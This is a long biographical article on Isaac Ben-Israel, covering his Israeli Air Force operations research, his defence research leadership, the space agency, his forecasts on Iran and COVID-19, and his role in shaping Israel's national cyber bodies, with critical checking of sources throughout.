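# Isaac Ben-Israel's career in Israeli defence, space, cyber and AI policy

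## What did Ben-Israel do in the Air Force and as head of defence research?

Isaac Ben-Israel (born 26 July 1949) is an Israeli military scientist, a retired major general and a professor at Tel Aviv University. He served from 1967 to 2002, mostly in the Israeli Air Force, and finished as head of the directorate that plans and funds Israel's military research. Many people know him better for his later work chairing the Israel Space Agency, leading the task forces behind the country's civilian cyber bodies and co-writing a proposal for a national AI strategy.

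He left school in 1967 and entered the armed forces through the Academic Reserve, a programme that lets recruits take a degree before they serve. According to Tel Aviv University's *Ben-Israel Isaac, Cohn Institute*, a CV from the late 1990s, he studied physics and mathematics until 1970. He returned to the university mid-career for a master's degree in the philosophy of science (1984 to 1986) and a doctorate in philosophy (1988).

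His early work was engineering. In 1972 he received the Israel Defense Prize, a state award for contributions to the country's defence. Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Isaac Ben-Israel* describes the winning work as an airborne weapon delivery system for the F-4E Phantom, an American-built fighter-bomber. Such a system works out when to release the bomb. If an aircraft in level flight at 250 metres a second releases its bomb one-fifth of a second late, the bomb lands about 50 metres too far. In 1976 he received an Air Force prize for Periscope, a computerised command-and-control system he developed as part of a team. No independent account separates his share in either project from that of his colleagues.

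### Operations research and the Osirak raid

Ben-Israel later headed the Air Force's Operations Research Branch. Operations research uses mathematics and statistics to plan operations, for example to estimate how many aircraft a raid needs. The branch's best-known problem concerned Osirak, a research reactor that French companies were building in Iraq and that Israeli intelligence believed could serve a weapons programme.

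Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*, by a former Israeli intelligence analyst, briefly describes the branch's work. The technical section of military intelligence gave the branch, then under Major Ben-Israel, drawings and data on the site. The branch had to work out which bombs would destroy the reactor and how many were needed. The dome of the reactor building was 21 metres high, and a spent-fuel pool reached 13 metres down behind thick cast-concrete walls. Intelligence officers did not learn the thickness of the walls until some time in 1980.

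The arithmetic behind such an estimate can be simple. Suppose, using illustrative numbers rather than the branch's own, that 16 bombs fall and each independently has a 20% chance of destroying the target. The chance that all 16 fail is 0.8^16, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. A planner would more often start with the confidence that the government wants and calculate the number of bombs needed. Reaching 95% takes 14 bombs, and reaching 99% takes 21.

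The assumption that the bombs succeed or fail independently is weak, because an error in the figure for the concrete would affect every bomb. Suppose there is one chance in four that such an error makes all the bombs useless, and that otherwise each has about a 27% chance of success. The average chance per bomb is still 20%, but the raid now succeeds only about 74% of the time, and adding more bombs cannot raise that above 75%. Smoke from the first hits, or the loss of an aircraft with its whole load, would also make the bombs' outcomes depend on one another. Dependence can also help, as when one bomb opens a hole for the next.

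Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor on 7 June 1981. A French engineer who went in with a torch that night found smashed concrete, and water where the fuel pool had been. Over the following days, the hits were found to be more accurate than the branch had forecast, according to Israel Defense, which gives no figures for the forecast or the result. The branch had been cautious, but a single raid is little evidence of whether its method was sound, because even a good forecast of a range of outcomes will sometimes be followed by a result at the better end of that range.

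*Israel Has Little to Fear from Iran*, a 2019 opinion column by Chafets, calls Ben-Israel "a key planner" of the operation. The intelligence analyst's account supports a narrower claim, that he ran the unit that calculated the bomb load. A working group under Nahum Admoni, deputy head of the Mossad, assembled the intelligence. Prime Minister Menachem Begin revived the preparations after his defence minister suspended them.

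### How to test an intelligence estimate

Ben-Israel's last Air Force post was head of the research division of Air Force intelligence, which analyses the information collected by other units. He was also publishing philosophy. He wrote articles on the logic of learning military lessons (1986) and on where Clausewitz went wrong (1988). In 1989 he published a book, *Dialogues on Science and Military Intelligence*, and an English journal article on the logic of the estimate process. A second book, *The Philosophy of Military Intelligence*, followed in 1999.

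An intelligence estimate is a judgement, based on incomplete reports, of what an adversary can or intends to do. Israelis who argue about estimates usually have October 1973 in mind, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israeli intelligence, even though it had plenty of reports. Its analysts believed Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and they thought the troops massing at the Suez Canal were on an exercise.

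The reports were consistent with both that belief and an attack. A report that is equally likely under two hypotheses doesn't change the odds between them, and neither do a hundred such reports. Ben-Israel's remedy came from Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who held that no number of confirming observations can prove a general theory, but one sound contrary observation can refute it. On this approach, the analyst writes down the estimate and its rivals, works out what each rules out, and sends the collectors to look for that. Just before the 1973 war, for example, the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which an exercise does not explain. The analyst keeps an estimate for now if it survives the search, and otherwise gives it up rather than inventing a special explanation for the contrary report.

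Others have since started from similar ideas. *Big Data and Strategic Intelligence* also begins with Popperian refutation, and recommends large data sets as a source of both hypotheses and facts that refute them. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), on the CIA's website, criticises two standard American handbooks for blaming failure on emotion and psychological bias and overlooking errors of inference.

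Paul Feyerabend, the philosopher best known for denying that science follows any fixed method, raised the most interesting objection in letters he exchanged with Ben-Israel between September 1988 and October 1990. Ben-Israel published the correspondence in the journal *Philosophia* in 2001. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, it concerns whether anyone can make an estimate without a conceptual framework, how to build one, and what risks it carries. Feyerabend doubted that a framework was necessary. Blake, in *Is Ontology Making Us Stupid?*, quotes him asking whether he needs a theoretical framework to get along with his neighbour, and asserting that "frameworks always put undue constraints on any interesting activity". One of Feyerabend's models was the lawyer who questions expert witnesses without being an expert. The events of 1973 seem to support his view, since a framework misled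 the analysts.

A defender of Ben-Israel could reply that an analyst with thousands of reports must decide which ones matter, and that this decision already depends on some idea of what the adversary is doing. Analysts who discard their written framework would still rely on an unwritten one, which nobody can test. On this view, the mistake in 1973 would be failing to settle beforehand what would count against the prevailing belief. This only partly answers Feyerabend, because analysts draw up the list of warning signs from within their framework, and the list may not include a new kind of surprise.

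Intentions are also hard to test for, because an adversary who has not yet decided to attack leaves no evidence of the decision, however well the analyst designs the test. In *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence*, Ben-Haim (2018) proposes "robust satisficing" for uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability. This means choosing the action that still gives an acceptable result if the estimate is badly wrong over the one that does best if it is right.

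### Military research and MAFAT

In 1991 (1990 in the older CV) Ben-Israel, a brigadier general in the 1990s, took charge of research and development for the armed forces. The job made him deputy head of MAFAT, the Ministry of Defense directorate that plans and funds military research and development. The ministry runs MAFAT jointly with the armed forces. In January 1998 he became head of MAFAT and a major general (*aluf*), the second-highest rank in the Israeli military.

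The journalist Amnon Barzilai (2001), in *A very bright new "Horizon". Soon the launch*, interviewed Ben-Israel for Haaretz as Ben-Israel prepared to leave, and described the head of MAFAT as in effect the defence establishment's chief scientist. The research budget had tripled in five years to about three billion shekels, some 10% of the defence budget excluding American aid, and Ben-Israel thought Israel needed to double it. Barzilai credited him with helping to change the high command's attitude to research. Ben-Israel said that most American spending went on platforms such as aircraft, while Israel preferred systems that make existing platforms more effective. The two fields Israel had added in those five years were satellites and information warfare, which included antivirus software.

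When asked for his main achievement, Ben-Israel chose a less visible one, bringing technology into small-scale fighting, which had been seen as soldiers facing soldiers with rifles and knives. MAFAT developed sensors for ambushes against Hezbollah in Lebanon and adapted them for use against Palestinians after the uprising of 2000, along with drones, camera balloons and devices that locate the source of gunfire. He said the same systems supported targeted killings, which require identifying the target well enough to spare bystanders and striking at the right moment. He also told Barzilai that Israel was preventing about 90% of attacks. That figure is his own, and he offered no way to tell how much of it was due to the technology.

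He had changed his mind about missile defence. As head of an Air Force department before the 1991 Gulf War, he had opposed the Arrow, an interceptor for ballistic missiles, as a waste of money. He told Barzilai that he changed his mind because Iraq's missiles hurt morale, though they did little damage, and because the United States was paying most of the Arrow's cost. MAFAT supervised the Arrow throughout his term. Israel was also working with the United States on a laser against short-range rockets. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Missile Update* (2000) records that the laser shot down one rocket in its first live test in June 2000 and two at once two months later, but describes its future as unclear.

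The missile-carrying drones were also meant to counter ballistic missiles. An earlier scheme would have hit a missile just after launch. In the late 1990s Ben-Israel and the Air Force commander, Eitan Ben-Eliyahu, argued for attacking the launchers instead, using fighter aircraft and the armed drones. Destroying a launcher stops it from firing again, but the attacker has to find it first, which is a reason to want an aircraft that can stay overhead for a long time. The Clinton administration did not agree to pay for the project. After the war in Afghanistan began, Ben-Israel saw a better chance of obtaining $400 million for a prototype. Israel meanwhile funded the work itself, with Israel Aircraft Industries as the main contractor, and he said progress was much slower as a result. The drone was still in development when he left, and there is no independent confirmation that the project ever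 produced a weapon that entered service.

In January 1998, the month Ben-Israel was appointed head of defence research, the reconnaissance satellite Ofeq-4 fell into the sea during its launch. That July, Barzilai (1998) reported in *Outer Space -- Clean Up Your Act* that a special team had finished its inquiry and that the date of the next launch was still unclear. Ben-Israel later said the choice was between building another satellite of the same type in about a year and waiting four years for a better one. The ministry chose to wait, despite the risk that the older Ofeq-3 would fail in the meantime, with commercial satellites as its fallback. Ofeq-3 stopped working at the end of 2000.

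The four years may partly reflect hindsight. Barzilai's *Remember, the launch of this satellite failed* (2000) cited a report in the American weekly *Defense News*, which had quoted Ben-Israel, that the next launch would take place that summer, which would have been before Ofeq-3 stopped working. Ofeq-5 went up on 28 May 2002, after a gap of about eighteen months and after Ben-Israel had left MAFAT. Hayadan's *The Israeli spy satellite was successfully launched* (2002) confirmed that it reached orbit. StrategyPage (2002) reported that its cameras could make out objects one metre across, compared with a published figure of 1.5 metres for Ofeq-3. Ben-Israel had promised a much finer resolution than that of commercial satellites, but the true figure is secret.

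Ofeq-5 was to be the first of several satellites. Barzilai described the plan in January 2001 in *Joining forces between Rafael and the aviation industry is essential for Israel*. Israel would spend three billion shekels over ten years to have enough satellites in orbit at once to shorten the time between spotting a missile threat and responding to it. Rafael, the state weapons developer, already had a rival idea. It wanted to launch satellites of under 100 kilograms from F-15 fighters, and claimed it could put up 25 of them for half of what the Ofeq satellites had cost to develop. Israel Aircraft Industries, which built the Ofeq series, objected to a second centre of expertise in such a small country. Ben-Israel found Rafael's idea attractive and wanted the ministry to make the two companies work together.

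The larger plan advanced slowly. Ofeq-6 failed at launch in 2004, and Hayadan described a long pause to learn from the failure before Ofeq-7 reached orbit in June 2007. By then, the series had gained two working satellites in the more than nine years since the loss of Ofeq-4. Biographies of Ben-Israel credit him with initiating the constellation. Barzilai, writing at the time, presented it as a programme of the defence establishment and quoted Ben-Israel only on the dispute between the companies.

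Ben-Israel received the Israel Defense Prize for the second time in 2001, but published accounts differ on why. Tel Aviv University says it was for "a project introducing a new concept of future warfare", while Chafets writes that both of his prizes were for developing weapons systems. EMET Prize's *Major General (Res.) Prof. Isaac Ben Israel*, a short official biography, mentions both awards without giving reasons. One project could fit both descriptions, but its name, its results and Ben-Israel's contribution remain classified. The launcher-hunting drones or the sensors for small-scale fighting would fit, but no public source connects the prize to either.

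## What did he do in the university, parliament and the space agency?

Ben-Israel left the armed forces in 2002 and became a professor at Tel Aviv University the same year. He had taught at its institute for the history and philosophy of science since 1989. According to Tel Aviv University, he ran its Curiel Centre for International Studies until 2004, then its Security Studies Program from 2004 to 2007 and again from 2010. He was deputy director of the university's school of government from 2005 to 2015. He also wrote books on science and security (2006) and on Israel's defence doctrine (2013).

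In 2002 he also founded the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security at Tel Aviv University. Ne'eman, a physicist, had set up the Israel Space Agency in 1983, and Ben-Israel later headed the workshop and the agency at the same time. *Major Gen. (Ret.) Prof. Isaac Ben-Israel*, a profile the university published for one of its space conferences, lists both positions.

Ben-Israel began his business career in 2002, when he founded RAY-TOP, a consulting firm that advises governments and companies on technology and strategy. He ran it as chief executive. He also sat on the research advisory board of the drug maker Teva from 2003 to 2007 and on the board of Israel Corp., a large holding company, from 2004 to 2007.

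His public and private roles began to overlap before he left MAFAT. From 2000 to 2002 he was a director of Israel Aircraft Industries, the contractor for the Ofeq satellites and the armed drone. The state owned the company, so he may have been on the board to look after the state's interest. He doesn't seem to have simply taken the company's side, since he spoke well of Rafael's rival satellite scheme in January 2001.

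Later he ran RAY-TOP while chairing the Space Agency and, from 2010, the National Council for Research and Development, which advises the government on science policy. At the same time he advised Singapore's government on research, joining its research and innovation council in 2012 and the board of its research agency in 2013. No public source names RAY-TOP's clients, so outsiders cannot check whether any had business with the bodies he chaired. There is no published evidence that any did.

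### Parliament and the laser

Ben-Israel took Shimon Peres's seat in the Knesset after it elected Peres president on 13 June 2007. Israelis vote for party lists, and when a member leaves the Knesset, the next candidate on the list takes the seat. Kadima, the centrist party that Ariel Sharon founded, had put Ben-Israel 31st on its list for the 2006 election and won 29 seats, and by June 2007 he was next in line.

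Ben-Israel was rumoured to prefer staying out of the Knesset, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Kadima's new MK says Olmert failed but shouldn't quit*. He took the seat and at once defended Prime Minister Ehud Olmert, whose government had fought a badly received war in Lebanon the year before. He said the government had failed, but he knew of no country where a government resigned for that reason. He was chairman of the Israel Space Agency when he accepted the seat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Space Agency head agrees to join Knesset*.

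He served on the foreign affairs and security, finance, and science committees. He also chaired a homeland security subcommittee and the Israeli–Indian friendship group. His published biographies list these posts but don't name any law or decision that resulted from them.

Ben-Israel had campaigned hardest for laser defence against rockets. A laser shot costs far less than an interceptor missile, which matters when the attacker's rockets are cheap. The American–Israeli laser tested in 2000 was too big to move, and the United States stopped funding a mobile version. Ben-Israel criticised the Israeli government for not carrying on alone. He repeated the argument during the fighting in Gaza and Lebanon in 2006, when he also called for a larger defence budget with more of it going to advanced technology.

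The Defence Ministry preferred Iron Dome, a missile system it chose in 2007. The laser of that time burned toxic chemicals, needed bulky equipment, and lost power in cloud and dust. It also had to hold its beam on one rocket before moving to the next, while a missile battery can have several interceptors in the air at once. If a salvo of ten rockets were within reach for 12 seconds and each took three seconds to destroy, one laser would stop four of them.

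Supporters of the laser could answer that a prototype had worked in 2000, while Iron Dome did not shoot down a rocket from Gaza until April 2011. But Iron Dome then worked well enough that Ben-Israel himself praised it. In his 2019 interview with Chafets, he said that 4,500 unguided rockets from Gaza had killed no Israeli civilians in 2014. In fact, rocket and mortar fire killed six civilians in Israel during that year's war. Israel has since returned to lasers with Iron Beam, an electric system that needs no chemical fuel and is meant to work alongside Iron Dome. That supports his view that lasers had a future, though it does little to show whether the chemical version deserved funding in 2006.

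Kadima's members again ranked him 31st in the primary before the 2009 election, too low to win a seat, and he left politics. In an interview with Ari Shavit, published in Haaretz on 23 December 2008, he attacked the political system and the media. The headline gave his conclusion that the strategic threat to Israel was its political system, not Iran.

### A civilian space programme

The Israel Space Agency, which he chaired from 2005, is a small body within the science ministry. It funds university research, signs agreements with foreign space agencies and pays for civilian missions. The defence establishment has a separate and much larger role, since it runs the Ofeq satellites.

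Ben-Israel wanted Israel's civilian space work to grow. In November 2005 he told Hayadan that the country should go into space rather than traditional industries, because space work adds more value and gives good scientists a reason to stay. He cited David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, who he said had earned all his degrees in Israel before leaving for America. Gross in fact earned his doctorate at Berkeley, but Israel did lose him to America.

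Ben-Israel made a fuller case for Israel's space industry in about 2010, in Hayadan's *I believe that in the end Iran will not have a bomb*. He said that Israel, as a small country, had naturally spent its first money on military satellites, but that the same technology could track pollution or help farmers. He cited an American ranking that put Israel seventh or eighth in the world in the scale of its space activity and second or third in innovation. He thought that with small investments the industry could export several billion dollars' worth a year. The space agency wanted Israel to reach fifth place in scale and to lead in very small satellites. Israel still had no national space policy, but a team set up on the president's initiative was drafting one.

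The argument works better for satellites than for rockets. Israel launches westward over the Mediterranean to avoid flying over hostile neighbours. This is against the Earth's rotation, so its rockets carry roughly 30% less payload. Military independence justifies that loss, but a commercial customer has no reason to accept it.

According to published accounts, the space agency's budget rose to $80 million in 2010, but in 2019 it was 51 million shekels, or about $14.5 million. The larger figure may be what the planners requested rather than what the treasury paid. Neither figure includes all space spending, because the government usually funded satellites project by project. Even so, the 2019 budget, nine years after the plan, fell far short of the programme Ben-Israel had described.

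The most successful mission of his term was Venµs, a satellite that Israel and France built to monitor vegetation. It cost Israel about $50 million and launched in 2017 on a European rocket. Israel also worked with Italy on Shalom, a satellite that would record each point on the ground in many narrow bands of colour. The project had a budget of $116 million, but the satellite had not launched when he left. Tauvex, an ultraviolet telescope begun before his term, was ready to fly on an Indian satellite until India removed it because of its weight. The agency ended the project in 2012.

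Hayadan reported that the science minister, Ofir Akunis, extended Ben-Israel's term in 2017, when Ben-Israel had been in the post for 12 years. Dan Blumberg succeeded him in July 2022. Ben-Israel therefore served for 17 years, so the figure of 22 years in The Jerusalem Post's *Isaac Ben-Israel to get International Astronautical Federation prize* must be a mistake.

The prize was the federation's Distinguished Service Award for 2024, which no Israeli had received before. The federation, which brings together space agencies, companies and universities, cited his contribution to astronautics and to the federation itself. JNS's *Tel Aviv University’s Professor Isaac Ben-Israel to receive Distinguished Service Award*, a press release from his own university, also calls him one of the founders of Israel's civilian space programme and space industry. Israel had a space agency 22 years before he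 chaired it and a satellite in orbit 17 years before, so the claim is true only if "civilian programme" means the expansion he argued for.

### Forecasts about Iran

Ben-Israel has often used simple arithmetic to argue that the public misjudges a danger. In October 2007, when he was in the Knesset, Ynet's *MK* reported his estimate that Iran was three to five years from a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated three to eight years. Ben-Israel reasoned that 3,000 centrifuges running for a full year make enough material for one bomb, and that Iran was still struggling to run that many.

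The rule of thumb is reasonable but overstates Iran's capacity. Enriching enough natural uranium for a simple bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. To do that in a year, each of the 3,000 machines would have to deliver about 1.7 units, and Iran's early models delivered roughly half that.

The period covered by his forecast ended in October 2012. By then Iran had installed more than 9,000 centrifuges at its main site but had no bomb. He had correctly forecast Iran's capacity, but his calculation could not show whether Iran would use it to make a weapon. That depended on decisions in Tehran, sabotage and foreign pressure.

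He also said that one bomb could not destroy Israel. He estimated that a weapon of 10 to 20 kilotons would kill people within 500 to 1,000 metres, and that 20,000 to 30,000 people live within 500 metres of a point in Tel Aviv. His lethal radius looks too small, since the bomb of about 15 kilotons dropped on Hiroshima killed around half the people 1.2 kilometres away, and some 140,000 people had died by the end of 1945. His population figure also looks too high, because at Tel Aviv's average density about 6,000 people live within 500 metres of a point, and reaching his number would take a radius of one kilometre. His conclusion still holds, because a state of seven million people would survive even a death toll like Hiroshima's.

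He still called an Iranian bomb an intolerable threat. He expected Sunni Arab states to build their own, and he did not believe that deterrence would hold among several nuclear powers in an unstable region. Iran might also feel free to attack through Hezbollah or Syria if it thought its bomb offset Israel's. In the interview of about 2010 he nonetheless predicted that Iran would never get one, because Western leaders understood the danger. He set no end date for the prediction, so it can never be confirmed, although an Iranian bomb would disprove it.

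By 2019 he was saying that Iran without nuclear weapons was a "highly exaggerated" threat, and he did not expect the threat to be worse in 20 years. He told Chafets that the Iranian air force belonged in a museum. He had not opposed the 2015 nuclear agreement, which he saw as an inspection deal that bought time. He was right about the balance of conventional forces, as Israeli aircraft met little resistance over Iran in the war of June 2025. But he had underrated Iran's missiles, which it fired directly at Israel in April and October 2024 and which killed about thirty people there in the 2025 war.

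A remark about the Palestinians in the same interview has held up less well. He said their attacks were painful but "not game changing", because they killed 10 to 15 Israelis a year, fewer than the number of men who killed themselves over divorce rulings. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in a day, as many as would die in 80 to 120 years at the rate he gave. An average from quiet years gives almost no information about the rare, very large attacks that matter most to a strategic assessment.

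### The 70-day epidemic

His best-known forecast was about COVID-19. On 13 April 2020, while Israel was under lockdown, he told Israeli television that the virus peaks after about 40 days and fades to almost nothing after 70, wherever it spreads and whatever governments do. He called the closures "mass hysteria", according to The Times of Israel's *Top Israeli prof claims simple stats show virus plays itself out*. He said the virus was killing one or two Israelis a day, compared with about 140 deaths on an ordinary day.

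Three days later, Ben-Israel (2020) set out the data in *The end of exponential growth*. Known cases in Israel had risen from one on 20 February to 12,758 on 16 April. New cases had peaked at about 700 a day around day 41 and were falling. Total cases had at first doubled every two to four days, but doubling now took about 30 days. He also presented calculations by Zvi Ziegler, a Technion mathematician, for Israel and twenty other countries. Daily new cases typically began at around 30% of the running total, fell below 10% after six weeks and below 5% a week later.

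Countries with and without lockdowns showed the same curve, so he inferred that lockdowns had not caused the decline. He recommended bringing half the workforce back by 19 April and all of it within another week or two, except in badly infected areas, while keeping masks, wider testing and a ban on large gatherings. He had no theory of why the disease should fade, but said the climate might be responsible or the virus might have its own lifespan.

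He told Israel National News that new cases would reach zero in two weeks, and that he was relying on past data and not trying to guess the future.

Gabi Barbash, a hospital director and former head of the Health Ministry, argued with him on air. Barbash said many more people would have died without the closures and Israel would be living with the virus for the next year. He urged the country not to let mathematicians "who know nothing about biology" decide when to lift the lockdown.

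The statistical problems in Ben-Israel's study do not depend on biology. New cases as a share of the running total fall even when the daily count holds steady, because the total keeps growing. If Israel had stayed at 700 new cases a day, the share would have dropped from 5.5% in mid-April to about 2% a month later. The daily counts in his study were better evidence of a slowdown, and they were falling.

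The comparison between countries was also weaker than it looked. Taiwan and South Korea had avoided lockdowns, but they did so by testing, tracing and isolating people. Singapore, another of his examples, had closed most workplaces and schools the week before he went on television. People also stay at home without an order when they hear that a virus is killing their neighbours.

Ziegler (2020), in *Pandemic Spread*, agreed that harsh restrictions were not the crucial factor, noting that the pattern was the same in Belarus, which imposed none. But he thought infections fell after the public became aware of the danger, and said the reasons needed study. If the virus slows because people are cautious, cases will return once they relax, whereas Ben-Israel's view that it burns out by itself implies that reopening is safe.

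Ben-Israel had reason to distrust the official forecasts. *The role of models as a decision-making support tool* (Niv-Yagoda, Barnea and Rubinshtein Zilberman, 2022) compared the three main models behind Israeli policy with what happened. Two teams projected between 8,600 and 21,600 deaths in the first wave, and a third projected 46,772. The actual number was 289. The lockdown may explain some of that gap, but the comparison cannot show how much.

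For a few weeks he seemed to be right. Day 70 fell on 30 April, and new cases dropped below 100 a day around then. On 17 May Israel reported only ten, according to The Daily Beast's *‘The Second Wave’ of COVID Hits Israel Like a Tsunami*. Three days later The Times of Israel ran an interview in which he said he had been right. Israel365 News' *Israeli Mathematician Accurately Predicted 40-Day Covid-19 Peak* (2020) quotes him defending his view. He found it "very amusing that people talk about a second wave" and asked how they could know there would be one. He added that infections and deaths had no explainable relationship, since the ratio between them varied a hundredfold between countries. Much of that variation came from how many people each country tested and how old its population was.

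The government had by then lifted most restrictions. Cases began to climb at the end of May and passed 1,000 a day by the end of June. On 1 July Eli Waxman, the physicist who had led the National Security Council's advisory team on the virus, said Israel had "lost control of the epidemic" (Kerstein, 2020, *Top Israeli Scientist Fears Country Has Lost Control of Coronavirus Pandemic*). Ben-Israel's preferred measure, the daily growth rate in total cases, would have shown little of this rise. With about 25,000 cases in total, 1,000 new ones made a growth rate of 4%, still under the 5% he had treated as safe for reopening.

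The Health Ministry's figures, as Niv-Yagoda and colleagues give them, show what followed.

| Wave | Confirmed cases | Peak cases in a day | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–May 2020 | 17,047 | 724 | 289 |
| June–November 2020 | 319,921 | 9,051 | 2,596 |
| December 2020–May 2021 | 502,819 | 10,123 | 3,541 |
| June–November 2021 | 504,587 | 11,346 | 1,782 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | 2,293,405 | 85,192 | 2,042 |

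Wider testing explains some of the growth in cases, but it does not explain why the second wave had nine times as many deaths as the first. The second wave also did not follow his timetable. It grew for about four months and peaked in late September, shortly after a new lockdown began on the 18th.

Haklai, Goldberger and Gordon (2022), in *Mortality during the first four waves of COVID-19 pandemic in Israel*, found 8,953 more deaths between March 2020 and October 2021 than in the same months of earlier years. Infections and excess deaths both fell quickly after the strict lockdowns, though the three Health Ministry researchers say they cannot prove that the lockdowns caused this. Deaths broadly followed infections, sometimes after a delay, a relationship Ben-Israel had said did not exist.

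## How did he shape Israel's cyber policy?

Israel's arrangements for protecting civilian computers go back to the late 1990s. In 1997 the government launched Tehila, which gave ministries a secure internet connection. A small unit in the Shin Bet, the internal security service, handled information security at embassies and state-owned companies. On 11 December 2002 a ministerial committee passed Resolution B/84, which put critical systems under state supervision even if a private company owned them.

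According to Tabansky's *Cyberdefense Policy of Israel* (2013), a steering committee decided which organisations were critical, beginning with just over a dozen. A new authority inside the Shin Bet supervised them and told each one what protection it needed, and the organisation paid for it. The government kept the army out because military control of civilian companies' computers would have raised legal and ethical problems.

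Ben-Israel said in 2017, in Israel Hayom's *Israeli cybersecurity a cut above*, that protecting infrastructure "was my initiative starting in the year 2000". The date fits, since he was then running MAFAT. Tabansky (2020), in *Israel Defense Forces and National Cyber Defense*, writes that MAFAT warned other parts of the government about weak civilian infrastructure at the turn of the century, and that the National Security Council then drew up a plan. He does not name Ben-Israel, and he is not fully independent, because he works at Ben-Israel's research centre and wrote a book with him. *Israel is a cyber superpower, the potential is endless* (Limor, 2020), a history based on an interview with a later head of the National Cyber Directorate, first mentions Ben-Israel in its account of 2010. MAFAT probably did warn the government, but the evidence that Ben-Israel personally started the effort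 is his own statement.

### The first task force

As of 2010, the arrangement covered power stations and banks' most important systems, but not small businesses or ordinary citizens. In Israel Defense's *The Fifth Fighting Space*, Ram Levi, who became the task force's secretary, describes a less obvious gap. No single clinic or local council is essential to the country, so none received the strongest protection, yet an attack on many at once would do serious damage.

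Two events in 2010 brought cyber security to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's attention: the discovery of Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged Iranian centrifuges, and his visit to Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. In Tel Aviv University's *How did Israel become a global cyber-power?*, Eviatar Matania, the first head of the National Cyber Bureau, calls the visit the turning point. Netanyahu first asked the National Security Council for a review, which, according to Tabansky, it seems not to have produced. Netanyahu then turned to Ben-Israel, who chaired the National Council for Research and Development. Ben-Israel accepted the task in August, and the project, called the National Cyber Initiative, formally began in November.

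About 80 people from the armed forces, ministries, universities and industry worked on it for six months. They sat in eight subcommittees, one of them classified. Staff of Ben-Israel's workshop at Tel Aviv University coordinated the work, and a consulting firm analysed the budget. The members had three questions to answer:

- How could Israel become one of the world's top five countries in cyber by 2015?
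- What infrastructure did it need for high-performance computing?
- What arrangements did it need to deal with threats?

Only the last is mainly about defence. The task force treated cyber as an industry that Israel could lead as well as a danger.

The task force submitted twelve recommendations, which Netanyahu discussed with its members in May 2011. The main one was to create a national body for cyber policy. The task force also wanted to expand the Shin Bet's information security authority into an operational body covering the whole civilian sector. Other proposals included a supercomputing centre, a national facility for simulating attacks, more cyber teaching in schools, and looser secrecy rules so that the army and universities could do research together.

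The government responded on 7 August 2011 with Resolution 3611, *Advancing National Cyberspace Capabilities* (Government of Israel, 2011). The resolution is the best evidence of Ben-Israel's influence, because it names him. It created the National Cyber Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office and gave the bureau's future head 90 days to submit a work plan "based on the working principles outlined by" Ben-Israel. The plan had to include the research centre, the supercomputing centre, better export procedures and a national "cyber defense shell".

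The Bureau had limited powers and was mainly an advisory body. It could decide which agency was responsible for a problem only when no agency clearly was, or when too many were involved. If the head of an affected agency objected, the disputed part of the Bureau's decision had no force until the prime minister or the cabinet ruled. The resolution did not apply to the army, the police, the Shin Bet, the Mossad or the defence industries. The government also left out the operational body that the task force had wanted.

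### Who founded the Bureau?

Ben-Israel's CV on Tel Aviv University's website says he "founded" the Bureau after leading the task force. The Jerusalem Post credits him with founding the National Cyber Directorate, which did not exist until 2015. The foreword to his 2015 book with Tabansky calls him "a chief cyber-strategist for Israel's government", a looser description that fits an adviser.

Resolution 3611 required the deputy director general of the Prime Minister's Office to set up a small team to establish the Bureau. Until the Bureau opened, the council that Ben-Israel chaired was to keep working on his recommendations in coordination with that team. Matania became head of the Bureau in January 2012, and Tabansky writes that he "established the organization and directed its work". As head for two three-year terms, Matania was responsible for recruiting the staff, choosing the programmes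 and negotiating with the security services.

Ben-Israel therefore designed the Bureau and played a short part in the transition, while Matania built it. In 2017 Ben-Israel described his role more modestly than in his CV, saying that the Bureau and the later operational authority each came out of a task force he had headed.

### The second task force and the Directorate

The 2011 omission led to a dispute between the Shin Bet and the Bureau, which both wanted to run the defence of civilian networks. Netanyahu had to choose between them, and in 2014 he appointed Ben-Israel to lead a second task force. That September, Netanyahu announced that a new civilian agency would do the job, and on 15 February 2015 the cabinet created the National Cyber Security Authority.

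The new Authority had to respond to attacks as they happened and run a national emergency response team that any company could call. According to the Government of Israel's *Advancing the National Preparedness for Cyber Security* (2015), it would also take over supervising critical systems from the Shin Bet within three years. The Authority and the Bureau remained separate units but together formed the National Cyber Directorate. The head of the Bureau led the Directorate and approved the Authority's work plans.

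Ben-Israel's role is harder to establish here than in 2011. His CV says the decision resulted from his task force, and Tabansky agrees that the government accepted his official recommendations after several rounds of consultation. Digital Watch's *Israel national cybersecurity strategy* instead traces the February 2015 decisions to a strategy that the Bureau developed. The resolution does not mention Ben-Israel, but it cites a 2011 clause that told the head of the Bureau to propose a defence concept. Both accounts may be true if Matania's staff wrote the strategy and Ben-Israel's review determined who should carry it out. The task force's report is not public, and part of the resolution is secret.

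Ben-Israel said publicly that he wanted a civilian agency because people dislike the government monitoring their email, and a service that hunts suspects has a reason to read it. The Authority's only task would be to remove malicious software. He compared it to a doctor, whom patients will tell about an embarrassing disease because the doctor only wants to cure it. If the Authority found evidence of a crime, it would pass this to the police or the Shin Bet, who would need a judge's order to monitor anyone.

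This is a good argument for separating the two jobs, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had made it more persuasive. But patients also trust doctors because the law punishes doctors who reveal their secrets. In 2015 the cabinet did not decide how much information the Authority could collect or with whom it could share it. It asked the Bureau to propose rules within 90 days for the attorney general to approve.

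The Authority opened in April 2016. The government kept it separate from the Bureau so that daily emergencies would not crowd out long-term planning, but on 17 December 2017 it merged the two into a single Directorate with a simpler chain of command. Matania left soon afterwards, and Yigal Unna, who came from the Shin Bet, succeeded him.

### Knowledge, people and demand

The central idea in Ben-Israel's policy is that universities, industry and the security services strengthen one another. A conscript might spend three years analysing attacks in Unit 8200, then study computer science and join a start-up. The security services may be the start-up's first customer, which helps it sell abroad. Its engineers bring what they have learned back to their old units during reserve duty. Universities supply research and graduates to both industry and the security services. Government spending on one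 part of this system should therefore benefit the others.

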